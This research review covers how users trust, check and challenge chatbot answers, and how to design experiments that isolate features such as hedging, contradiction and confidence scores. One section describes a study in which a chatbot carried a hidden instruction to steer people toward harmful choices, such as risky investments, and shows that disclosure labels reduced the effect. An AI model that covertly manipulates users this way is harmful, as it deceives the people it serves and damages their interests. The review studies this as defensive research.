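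Slow answers did make visitors less likely to ask a second question. Doubling the wait lowered the chance by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23%. Nearly all of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 percentage points less likely to ask another question than in the fastest tenth.

Tan and colleagues found no such drop in prompts, but their participants had tasks to finish, and a study of 240 people was too small to detect an effect of one or two points.

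The same pattern appears in WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. In 4.4 million replies, Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that doubling the delay reduced the chance of a user sending another message by about one percentage point, from an average of 39%. This result is less consistent than the one from compar:IA. For GPT-4-class models, and for users in the United States, the estimates based on congestion were too imprecise to show an effect in either direction.

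A laboratory study of conversations with virtual characters, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), also found that delays made people less willing to continue. Most participants said they would use the fastest system and rejected the slowest. Delays lowered trust too, an effect Tan and colleagues did not find with written answers. Perhaps people expect a character to reply promptly but are used to waiting for text.

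A user who stops asking questions may have lost patience, found what they needed or stopped believing the chatbot. How busy the provider is has little to do with whether an answer is right, so impatience is the most likely reason for the drop in questions. The drop is therefore not evidence that people believed slow answers less.

### What users write back

Biswas and Lin studied 489,283 pairs of an AI answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from WildChat and from ShareChat, a collection of publicly shared conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The researchers used a language model to classify the users' replies. In 368,644 pairs, the answer contained something checkable and the user's reply engaged with it. Users accepted the answer in 71.3% of these pairs and checked or challenged it in the other 28.7%.

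What users did with one answer was related to what they did with the next:

| Reply to one answer | Accepted the next | Checked the next | Challenged the next | Other reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 64.8% | 8.2% | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| Checked | 43.8% | 21.9% | 17.4% | 16.9% |
| Challenged | 39.9% | 10.4% | 34.6% | 15.0% |

Users were more than three times as likely to challenge an answer if they had challenged the previous one than if they had accepted it (34.6% against 10.1%). Most of this gap reflects differences between conversations, some of which contain many disputes throughout, perhaps because the task is hard or the user is sceptical. When Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, about 18 points of the 25-point gap remained. At most about a quarter of the gap can therefore come from one challenge leading to another.

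The chatbots often claimed authority without providing a link. Phrases that appeal to research, experts or reports appeared in 31.9% of the answers, while web addresses appeared in 1.33%, a ratio of 24 to 1. The true gap is probably smaller, but its size is unknown. In a small check, a human reader agreed with only about two thirds of the flagged phrases, which would reduce the ratio to about 16 to 1. The saved transcripts can also omit links that users saw. Only 0.5% of Perplexity's saved answers contained a web address, although Perplexity is a search engine that provides sources with its answers.

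Users were slightly more likely to check an answer if it was hedged. Relative to acceptance, checking was 10% more common after hedged answers than after unhedged ones, and challenging was 4% more common. If users checked 100 unhedged answers for every 600 they accepted, they would check about 110 hedged answers for every 600 accepted. In conversations about technical problems, checking was 8% more common after hedged answers, but challenging was 14% less common. Someone whose code still doesn't work may have less to dispute if the chatbot only suggested a possible cause.

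Users also checked and challenged refusals, relative to accepting them, about twice as often as other answers. That fits the experiment in which people were less satisfied with refusals than with wrong answers.

Overall, the wording of an answer did little to predict how the user replied. A statistical model given only which features an answer contained scored 0.55 at predicting what the user did next, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model given the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation scored 0.59.

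### What the logs leave out

Users checked and challenged answers with links more often than answers without them, even after Biswas and Lin adjusted for differences between platforms. Links might give users material they can use to challenge an answer. But users who already doubt an answer may also ask for a source, receive a link and keep questioning. The records can't show how far each explanation holds, because the links weren't randomly assigned. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, which did assign links randomly, links made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.

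Comparing models has the same problem. In WildChat, users checked or challenged 20.1% of answers from one version of GPT-3.5 and 34.8% of answers from a later version of GPT-4o. The newer model was probably not less believable, since people may have been asking it harder questions or may have become more critical of chatbots by the time it came out.

The sample also leaves out every answer that received no reply, so it misses users who believed an answer and closed the window, as well as users who found it absurd and went elsewhere. A user who sent an "accepting" reply may still privately doubt the answer. The labels also contain errors, since a human reader agreed with 81% of the "accepting" labels they checked.

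### What users want from a confidence score

Before their experiment on confidence labels, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for a chatbot that displayed its confidence in answers about a medicine. Participants agreed that knowing the chatbot's confidence would be useful, but disagreed about what a score such as 85% would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

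These differences could affect what people check. Someone who thinks 85% of the answer is accurate may look for one bad sentence and trust the rest. One participant thought a high confidence score meant the chatbot had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

Most interview participants preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact. In the later experiment, people trusted the chatbot slightly less when it showed a percentage than when it showed a "high" or "low" label. The preferences people state in interviews therefore don't reliably predict what will make them trust an answer.

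Another participant expected to be "very mad" if a confident answer turned out to be wrong, and would probably stop using AI. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American adults, about 80% had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days, and all of them still used AI at least monthly. Many people therefore keep using chatbots after finding errors, but the survey can't measure how many stop, because it excluded people who had given up on AI.

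For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used chatbots. When asked how AI errors had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. At least two people seem to have lost trust because of an example in the survey itself. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

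### Saying and doing

Warren and colleagues surveyed a sample designed to be representative of American adults who use AI, and 94.7% said they verified chatbot answers some of the time. Another 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The most common method was looking for more information online. The least common were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots.

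Other studies give very different figures for how many people always check. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 199 people used a chatbot in a search task and then explained how they decided whether to trust it. The table compares their accounts with the two surveys and with the number of people who opened sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

| | People | Always | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
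| Warren and colleagues, survey | 1,000 | 1% | 95% | 4% |
| Ryser and colleagues, survey | 187 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| *The Decision to Verify*, accounts after a task | 199 | 17% | 58% | 26% (did not mention checking) |
| Kim and colleagues, sources opened | 308 | 15% | 24% | 61% |

The samples and questions differ. Warren and colleagues asked how often people took each of seven specific steps, which may have reminded them of times they had skipped one. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and invited people to comment in their own words. Some of those who claimed to check everything also admitted to accepting AI summaries without question, so the answer "always" seems to partly reflect what people think they should do.

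In the surveys, almost everyone says they check sometimes. In the experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, but many of them could still truthfully say the same, because each person saw only four answers with sources. Someone who checks one answer in eight, at random, would have a 59% chance of checking none of the four.

People also had little reason to check, because the questions were about odd facts and a wrong answer had no consequences. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 39% of people said they double-checked when a subject was important or high-stakes. Several of Ryser and colleagues' respondents chose not to check simple facts. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people would ignore sources when asking about a medicine, but it does show that people who say in a survey that they "sometimes" check may check very little.

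Why people check an answer may matter more than how often they check. In *The Decision to Verify*, people mostly said they checked when an answer sounded wrong. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents likewise checked only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Checking on this basis can catch clumsy or implausible errors, but a fluent wrong answer on an unfamiliar subject will not sound wrong, so people who rely on how an answer sounds will be least likely to check it.

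### Thinking aloud with ChatGPT

In a preliminary study in June 2024, Kim and colleagues observed how people check a chatbot's answers when they can talk to it. Sixteen participants each answered three questions with the help of GPT-4o, thinking aloud as they worked. The questions included whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Half the participants had technical knowledge of language models. All of them could open sources that ChatGPT provided but could not search the web themselves.

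ChatGPT's first answer was right in 34 of the 48 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of those. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those. It gave no answer in the remaining case. Participants were no less confident when they adopted a wrong answer (an average of 6.15 out of 7) than when they adopted a right one (5.97). With only 13 wrong first answers, the true rate of overreliance could be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The model is also now old.

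The participants then tried the same questions again, with suggestions for follow-up prompts such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They kept their earlier answer in 44 of 47 cases and changed from a wrong answer to a right one in the other three. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8, so more conversation raised confidence much more often than it corrected an answer. Some said they were more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times.

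Sources helped more. Over both rounds, participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases. One question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT used the wrong board size, but the participant first judged the answer correct and discovered the error only by opening a source. In the first round, however, participants rarely asked for sources, and ChatGPT provided them in only 17 of the 48 cases.

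Contradictions also made people look more closely. The participant who noticed that ChatGPT had given two dates for Tesla's first car spent three more rounds checking individual facts and reached the right answer. Another disagreed with ChatGPT after it answered simple questions inconsistently.

### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

The table compares the results by feature. Only some of the laboratory experiments measured belief, and none of the field studies did.

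| | Laboratory | Field records | Users' own accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that appears very fast | Slightly lower ratings at most | Far fewer votes | Some found fast text shallow |
| Longer wait | Answers seem more thoughtful, with no clear effect on belief | No clear effect on votes, fewer follow-up questions | Most prefer the fastest system |
| Displayed uncertainty | Hedges lower agreement | Slightly more checking after hedges | People want it but interpret it differently |
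| Contradiction | Lowers agreement in short texts | No direct evidence | A reason to doubt and ask again |
| Sources | Help with wrong answers, though most people open none | Rare in saved transcripts, and followed by more checking | Many people say they review them |
| Leading questions | Change beliefs, mainly through the answer | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |

Laboratory and deployment results differ most on the effect of how text appears. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people rated the quality of very fast text only slightly lower than that of text at a comfortable pace. On compar:IA, replaying a text halved its share of decisive votes. One reason may be that people on compar:IA saw two answers side by side, and the thumbs-up ratings suggest that this contrast roughly doubled the penalty. Decisive votes also exclude visitors who saw no difference between the answers.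 These reasons may not explain the whole gap, though, and the laboratory result could underestimate how much delivery matters to people asking their own questions.

The evidence on contradictions is more consistent, since people say they doubt contradictory answers and also do so in experiments. But doubt helps only if people can resolve the contradiction. Users who saw ChatGPT change its answer could ask it more questions. Experiment participants who saw randomly placed contradictions could not, and seeing them did not make the participants more accurate.

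Interviews, an experiment and chat logs all suggest that people check a chatbot's answers more when it displays uncertainty. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees said a confidence score would show "how much research I should put in myself". In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges reported more web searches for hedged answers than for others. The association between hedging and checking is much weaker in the chat logs, but the logs don't record web searches, so they may miss most of the checking that hedges cause.

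## Designs that isolate one feature

Many of the experiments described so far compared answers that differed in more than one way. For example, the contradictory explanations about Brazil and echidnas also revealed the right answer. To isolate one feature, researchers first have to identify what else changes with it.

### Why random assignment is not enough

Random assignment makes the groups of readers alike, but not the texts they read. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (2023), point out that nobody can change a feature such as hesitation directly. They have to change the words, and the new words may also be longer or vaguer. A comparison of two texts therefore measures the joint effect of everything that differs between them:

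observed difference = effect of the intended feature + effect of whatever changed with it

Fong and Grimmer illustrate the error with invented figures for political adverts. Negativity lowers turnout by 5 points in adverts that leave out policy and by 11 in adverts that discuss it, so its average effect is 8 points if half of all adverts discuss policy. But policy discussion, which raises turnout, appears in a quarter of the negative adverts and two thirds of the others. Simply comparing the two groups therefore gives an effect of 10.7 points, even though viewers were randomly assigned to adverts.

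The simple comparison gives the right answer under four assumptions:

- A person's response depends only on the text that person reads.
- Chance decides who reads which text.
- Every mix of the other features that matter occurs both with and without the feature under study.
- Those other features are equally common in both sets of texts, or do not affect the response.

Random assignment of readers does nothing to guarantee the last of these, and it is the one that most often fails.

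Testing a single pair of texts gives a narrow result, even if the texts differ only in the feature being studied. A hedge that lowers belief in a short answer about Brazil may have no effect in a long one about tax. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles that used texts as treatments, all from two leading political science journals. In 47 of them, each condition used only one text, and in 29, some other feature might have explained the effect.

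Fong and Grimmer's remedy is to write many versions of each text. For an experiment on American support for protesters in Hong Kong, they wrote 100 versions of the argument that the United States had made a legal commitment to the territory. The argument raised support by 5.2 points out of 100 in 2019 and by 2.7 when they repeated the experiment in 2020. Texts with this argument also mentioned dates more often, which might have influenced readers too. Because only some versions contained dates, Fong and Grimmer could adjust for them afterwards, and the estimated effects fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5 points. With one text per condition, they would have needed a new experiment to separate the effect of the argument from that of the dates.

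A language model told to change one feature of a text may also change whatever usually goes with that feature in the texts it learned from, as Imai and Nakamura (2024) explain in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that models asked to improve human writing produced more complex sentences and often removed references. If readers believed such a rewrite less, the reason might be the missing references rather than the more complex sentences.

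Imai and Nakamura adjust for these side effects statistically. An open model writes or reproduces every text, and the researchers record the numbers that represent each text inside the model. They then train a second program to predict readers' responses from those numbers, which lets them identify the other features that matter. The method requires separability, meaning that the feature under study can be changed without changing the others. If a text's other features make it almost certain to contain that feature, there is no comparable text without it, and the adjustment becomes unreliable.

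Hedging and length seem separable in this sense, but contradiction and accuracy are not fully separable, because at least one of two contradictory statements must be false. The method also suits large collections (Imai and Nakamura's main example draws on 1,246 candidate biographies) better than a dozen hand-written answers, so most chatbot experiments will have to rely on careful design.

### A design for each feature

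A manipulation check tests whether readers experienced the change that the researchers intended. The table gives one for each design.

| Feature | Test arm | Control arm | Manipulation check | Quantity estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency: wording | Clumsy text | Smooth text of the same length with the same claims | Reading time and rated ease | Effect of wording on belief in right and wrong answers |
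| Fluency: pace | Streamed text | The same text, shown whole after the same total wait | Rated comfort of reading | Effect of watching the text appear, apart from the wait |
| Contradiction | A sentence that clashes with an earlier one | An equally long sentence that does not | Whether readers can point out the clash afterwards | Effect of a planted clash in right and wrong answers |
| Displayed uncertainty | Scores that track correctness | The same scores shuffled among the answers, and no scores | Readers' estimates of how often low-scored answers were right | Effect of showing scores, and of their accuracy |
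| Prompt structure | A leading question | A neutral question, with each question paired with the answers to both | Whether readers recall the question and think the answer fits it | Separate effects of the question and the answer |

When researchers vary the wording of an answer, it is hard to keep its claims fixed. They can list the claims first, write both versions from the list, and ask people who do not know the hypothesis which claims each version makes and how firmly. They can also use awkward word order in some of the clumsy texts and rare words in others. If only the rare words change belief, readers may be judging the author's expertise instead of reacting to difficulty. Some participants should give no truth rating before they read, because a first rating can suppress the effect of fluency. Ratings of reading ease can be used to check that the versions differ in fluency, but the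 main analysis should not adjust for them. Wording is supposed to affect belief through ease, so adjusting for it would remove part of the effect.

A planted contradiction should not reveal the right answer. In the Brazil case, it can involve a side detail. Both versions might state that Brazil was a Portuguese colony until 1822. One then continues "It finally became a republic in 1889" and the other "It was still a colony in 1889". Neither sentence helps anyone work out Brazil's share of the population.

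Readers who know some Brazilian history may still react to the false date rather than the contradiction. A further control arm could use a version in which Brazil stopped being a colony in 1922 and was still one in 1889. That version is consistent but contains two false statements, whereas the contradictory version contains one. If readers believe the contradictory version less, falsehood alone cannot explain the difference.

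The check on noticing can also be used to estimate how much a contradiction affects people who notice it. Suppose a contradiction lowers agreement by 13 points, and 60% of people report a contradiction in the contradictory text and 10% in the consistent one. If a contradiction affects only people who notice it, noticing one lowers agreement by 13 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 26 points. Imai and Nakamura use the same technique, known as an instrumental variable, for features that readers may or may not perceive. Comparing people who noticed with people who didn't would be less reliable, since careful readers may be both more likely to notice and harder to persuade.

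For the same reason, researchers should not drop participants who fail a manipulation check. If they removed everyone who missed the contradiction, they would compare careful readers in one arm with all readers in the other.

Experiments on displayed uncertainty need two control groups, one that sees shuffled scores and one that sees none, because both the presence of a score and its accuracy can affect users. Suppose 20 of 40 answers are wrong, and 20 of the 40 get a low confidence score. In the accurate arm, 15 of the low scores go to wrong answers and 5 to right ones. In the shuffled arm, 10 go to each. Both groups see the same number of low scores, so a difference between them comes from accuracy, while a difference between the shuffled group and the group without scores comes from the presence of scores. People who take every low score at face value will do better in the accurate arm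 even if they learn nothing. To test whether people also learn how far to trust the scores, researchers can tell half of each group after every answer whether it was right.

Experiments that compare several displays of uncertainty also have to keep the amount of doubt they suggest similar. When Villavicencio and colleagues compared scores for answers, steps and words, two authors independently looked for questions on which one display suggested much more uncertainty than another.

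To isolate the effect of prompt structure, researchers can use a yoked design, in which some people see one question paired with the answer to another. The figures below are invented and show average belief in a claim after reading.

| | Answer to the neutral question | Answer to the leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the neutral question | 50% | 60% |
| Saw the leading question | 53% | 63% |

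An ordinary experiment would compare 50% with 63% and find a 13-point effect of leading questions. In the full table, 10 of those points come from what the model wrote and 3 from how people read it. Leung and Urminsky's test with identical search results corresponds to a single column of such a table. The main risk is that an answer visibly doesn't match the question it is paired with. An answer that opens with "Yes" makes no sense after a "why" question, so the researchers need answers that fit both wordings.

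### One experiment from hypothesis to analysis

Psychologists would expect a contradiction to lower belief less when the prose is smooth, because readers are less likely to notice it. None of the experiments on AI answers described earlier tested this.

A suitable experiment would vary the wording (smooth or clumsy), the planted sentence (contradictory or consistent) and the AI's answer (right or wrong). With 48 yes-or-no questions and eight versions of each answer, the researchers would have to write and check 384 texts. Each participant would read answers to 16 of the questions, four for each combination of planted sentence and correctness, with versions assigned to questions at random. Each participant would see only smooth or only clumsy wording, because anyone who saw both would notice the contrast. After each answer, participants would choose yes or no and rate the claim's probability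 from 0 to 100. A separate group would answer the questions without AI as a baseline.

This design includes a contradiction in half of the answers, far more than people see in ordinary use, which may make participants more wary. Fewer contradictions would be more realistic but would require more participants.

The preregistration contains these points:

- **Hypothesis:** a contradiction lowers agreement with the AI by fewer percentage points in smooth prose than in clumsy prose.
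- **Exclusions:** only people who fail an attention check that comes before the first answer, so that the version they read cannot affect who stays in.
- **Manipulation check:** after the last question, participants reread four of the texts and look for statements that cannot both be true.
- **Sample:** 650 people, with no early look at the results.

The analysis then uses one model for all the judgements:

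log odds of agreement = baseline + contradiction + wording + correctness + their interactions + person + question

The last two terms account for people who agree with nearly everything and questions on which nearly everyone agrees. Statisticians call them random effects because they treat the people and questions in the study as samples from larger groups. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that a model must treat items, here the questions, this way to support conclusions about new ones. Kim and colleagues used random effects for the general level of agreement. This experiment also needs them for the size of the effects, because a contradiction may be obvious in one answer and hard to notice in another.

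How the analyst codes the wording affects what the results mean. If smooth wording is 0 and clumsy wording is 1, the contradiction term gives the effect of contradiction in smooth prose only. With codes of −0.5 and +0.5, it gives the average effect across smooth and clumsy prose. Gelman (2023) recommends the second coding in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*.

The analyst also has to choose a scale for measuring changes in agreement. A fall from 90% to 80% and a fall from 60% to 40% both divide the odds by 2.25, but the first is 10 percentage points and the second is 20. Because the hypothesis is about percentage points, the analyst has to convert the model's estimates to that scale before testing it.

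To test the prediction, a study has to compare the contradiction's effect in clumsy prose with its effect in smooth prose. If it instead tests each effect separately and finds a significant one only in clumsy prose, the prediction may look confirmed even if the two effects hardly differ. The research methods blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the likely reasons why so many studies of interactions appear to succeed.

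### How many people, and how many questions

Power is the chance that an experiment will give a significant result if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two percentages, p₁ and p₂, and one judgement per person, the number of people required in each group is about:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

An experiment needs about 163 people per group to detect a difference between 83% and 70% agreement, roughly the gap that Kim and colleagues found for contradictory explanations. Detecting an interaction requires many more people.

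| What the experiment should detect | Total people, one judgement each |
|---|---|
| A 13-point effect in two groups | 326 |
| A 13-point interaction (contradiction lowers agreement by 13 points in clumsy prose and 0 in smooth) | About 1,300 |
| A 6.5-point interaction (13 points in clumsy prose and 6.5 in smooth) | About 5,200 |

An interaction is a difference between two differences, each estimated from only half the sample. Gelman shows that this doubles the uncertainty of the estimate, so detecting an interaction takes four times as large a sample as detecting a main effect of the same size. An interaction half as large as the main effect needs 16 times the sample. A study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half its size, and if it does detect that interaction, the estimate will on average be more than three times the true size.

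*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the required sample size also depends on the shape of the interaction. If a contradiction raised agreement by 13 points in one kind of prose and lowered it by 13 in the other, the interaction would be 26 points, and 326 people would be enough. But there is no reason to expect such a reversal here.

Collecting several judgements from each person reduces the number of people needed. In the experiment on wording and contradiction, about 400 people making 16 judgements each could detect a 6.5-point interaction if it were the same size for every question. In practice it will vary between questions, and recruiting more people does not make up for having too few questions. The next table assumes that the effect of a contradiction varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the interaction varies between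 questions with the same standard deviation.

| Questions in the set | People required, 16 judgements each |
|---|---|
| 12 (each person sees some questions twice) | No number is enough |
| 24 | About 1,800 |
| 48 | About 650 |
| 96 | About 500 |

With 12 questions, the average interaction could easily be 3 points higher or lower just because of which questions the researchers picked. Testing a million participants would give a very precise estimate for those 12 questions, but the average interaction across other questions would still be uncertain. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations in which small effects needed more than 100 items. Participants would tire if they judged that many, so each should see only some of them.

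Simonsohn (2025) argues in *Stimulus Plots* that five to ten well-chosen items are often enough, because an item that produces an effect for the wrong reason is a bigger risk than having too few items. He also recommends plotting the effect for each item instead of reporting only an average.

One of his examples is a study with 20 pairs of stories about whether it is acceptable to reveal someone's secret wrongdoing. On average, people found it more acceptable when the wrongdoing was intentional, but only 11 of the 20 pairs showed a significant effect. The largest effect came from a pair about a man who had cut himself, on purpose in one version and while chopping vegetables in the other. Readers may have wanted to get him help rather than to punish intentional wrongdoing.

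*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the article behind Simonsohn's post, adds a procedure for choosing items systematically, so that other researchers can repeat the choice. Ten items may be enough to show that smooth prose can hide a contradiction, but not to estimate how much it does so in chatbot answers generally. Plotting each item's effect takes almost no work in either case. For the three self-contradictory explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment, a plot would show whether the echidna question accounted for most of the gap.

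### Pre-written answers and live conversation

Pre-written answers make these designs possible, because everyone in a condition reads the same words. But participants cannot ask follow-up questions, and they may behave differently than they would in a live conversation. In Kim and colleagues' live sessions with ChatGPT, people opened sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the experiment with pre-written answers. A researcher watched the live sessions, so the conversation may explain only part of that difference.

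In a live experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to steer them towards a harmful choice, such as a high-risk investment. About half of the participants saw a notice after the third reply warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface labelled manipulative replies for them, and they could open an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim behind it.

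| | No disclosures | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief shift towards the chatbot's aim (points out of 100) | 15.3 | 3.3 |
| Average rise in confidence (points out of 100) | 11.2 | 10.7 |
| Trusted the chatbot's intentions (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 3.5 |

The disclosures reduced the shift by 12.1 points after adjustment for differences between the eight topics (95% confidence interval about 8 to 16). The effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Smith and colleagues had planned for a smaller effect of 0.35, which takes about 260 people to detect, and recruited nearly twice that many for precision.

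The experiment is strong evidence that the whole interface works against this chatbot, but it cannot show which part is responsible because the notice, labels and explanations appeared together. A notice about manipulation also reveals what the researchers expect of participants. The two groups did not read the same replies either. The chatbot had instructions to back off when people resisted, so anyone the labels made more argumentative would have received gentler messages.

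A yoked design could separate these routes. New participants would read the same finished conversations with or without the labels, so any difference in their beliefs would come from the labels alone.

Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the disclosures might have made people better at spotting bad advice or just more suspicious of all advice. Telling these apart would require a group with an honest chatbot. The difference would matter in practice because real labels would contain mistakes. Smith and colleagues took their labels from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, and a language model given the same task hardly agreed with them.

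As a compromise, researchers can show participants a pre-written answer, measure their belief, and then let them talk to a live chatbot. The first measurement isolates the feature's effect, and a second shows whether that effect persists after the conversation. However, participants' first rating may anchor their second.

### Models that change and participants who use AI

A live chatbot can also change during the study. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that researchers whose data collection spans an update may compare two systems as if they were one. Researchers can run all conditions every day so that an update affects every group equally. They can also record the model's version and save each reply to check for changes afterwards. A model with downloadable weights avoids the problem, since nobody else can update the researchers' copy. Pre-written answers also avoid it, but they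 become outdated. Kim and colleagues collected all of theirs within four days in 2024, from a model that is now old.

Participants may use AI to answer the questions. If a fifth of the judgements came from a chatbot and did not depend on the version shown, a 13-point effect would shrink to 10.4 points, and the experiment would need about 56% more people to detect it.

However, excluding those participants can make the problem worse. A hedge may prompt someone to consult a second chatbot, so removing people who checked would remove part of the hedge's effect. It is better to ask everyone at the end whether they used any other AI, promise that their answer will not affect their payment, and report the results with and without those who did.

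Some researchers replace participants with language models. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this substitution in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. They had 391 people in the UK rate three topics, such as universal basic income, on a five-point scale before and after reading Reddit comments. Six models then simulated each person from a description of their demographics and personality.

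None of the models could reproduce people's starting views. When given the real starting views, five of the six got the final views right on average, but their errors for individuals averaged 0.64 to 0.82 points on the five-point scale. Simulated people changed their minds more often than real people but by smaller amounts, and the models failed to predict which comments people would find convincing.

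In experiments on chatbot answers, the pattern of change across readers matters most. If every simulated reader changes slightly, the simulation cannot show whether a label makes all readers a little warier or makes a few reject the answer. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, are no longer the latest. Newer ones may do better, although the newer models in the test were not consistently more accurate than the older ones.

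Simulated participants can also respond as if the experiment had changed more than it did. *From Prompts to Constructs* describes a model that was told a product cost $8 instead of $5 and responded as if competitors' prices had changed too. A model told that an answer has a confidence score of 55% might respond as if the question were harder, and the comparison would then no longer isolate the effect of the score. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends checking any simulation against data from people and not assuming that a result from one model holds for another. Simulation may still be useful for rehearsing an analysis or finding a confusing instruction before real participants see it.

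### Debriefing after false answers

An experiment on overreliance has to show people false answers, and some people will believe them. Researchers can limit the harm by choosing low-stakes questions and by warning everyone beforehand that the AI may be wrong, although the warning may make people more cautious than usual. Shuffled confidence scores also mislead people, so a debriefing should explain those too.

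Smith and colleagues debriefed participants in two steps. They first revealed the manipulation and the chatbot's hidden aim and asked participants to rate the advice again, then fully explained the study at the end. Ratings fell in both groups, but participants who had seen no disclosures during the conversation still rated the advice higher than those who had seen them. Participants did not rate the original belief again, so the experiment cannot show whether the debriefing reversed the 15-point shift.

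Trust in AI assistants in general also fell in both groups. Smith and colleagues attribute this to the manipulative chatbot, but people gave these ratings after learning about the deception, so the debriefing could have caused some of the fall. A debriefing that reveals only that some answers were false could also lower trust and leave people doubting the true answers.

It is safer to give the correct answer to every question the person saw, with a short reason, and then ask the questions again. Because people can forget corrections, researchers should also repeat the questions about a week later and send a second correction to anyone who has gone back to the wrong answer.
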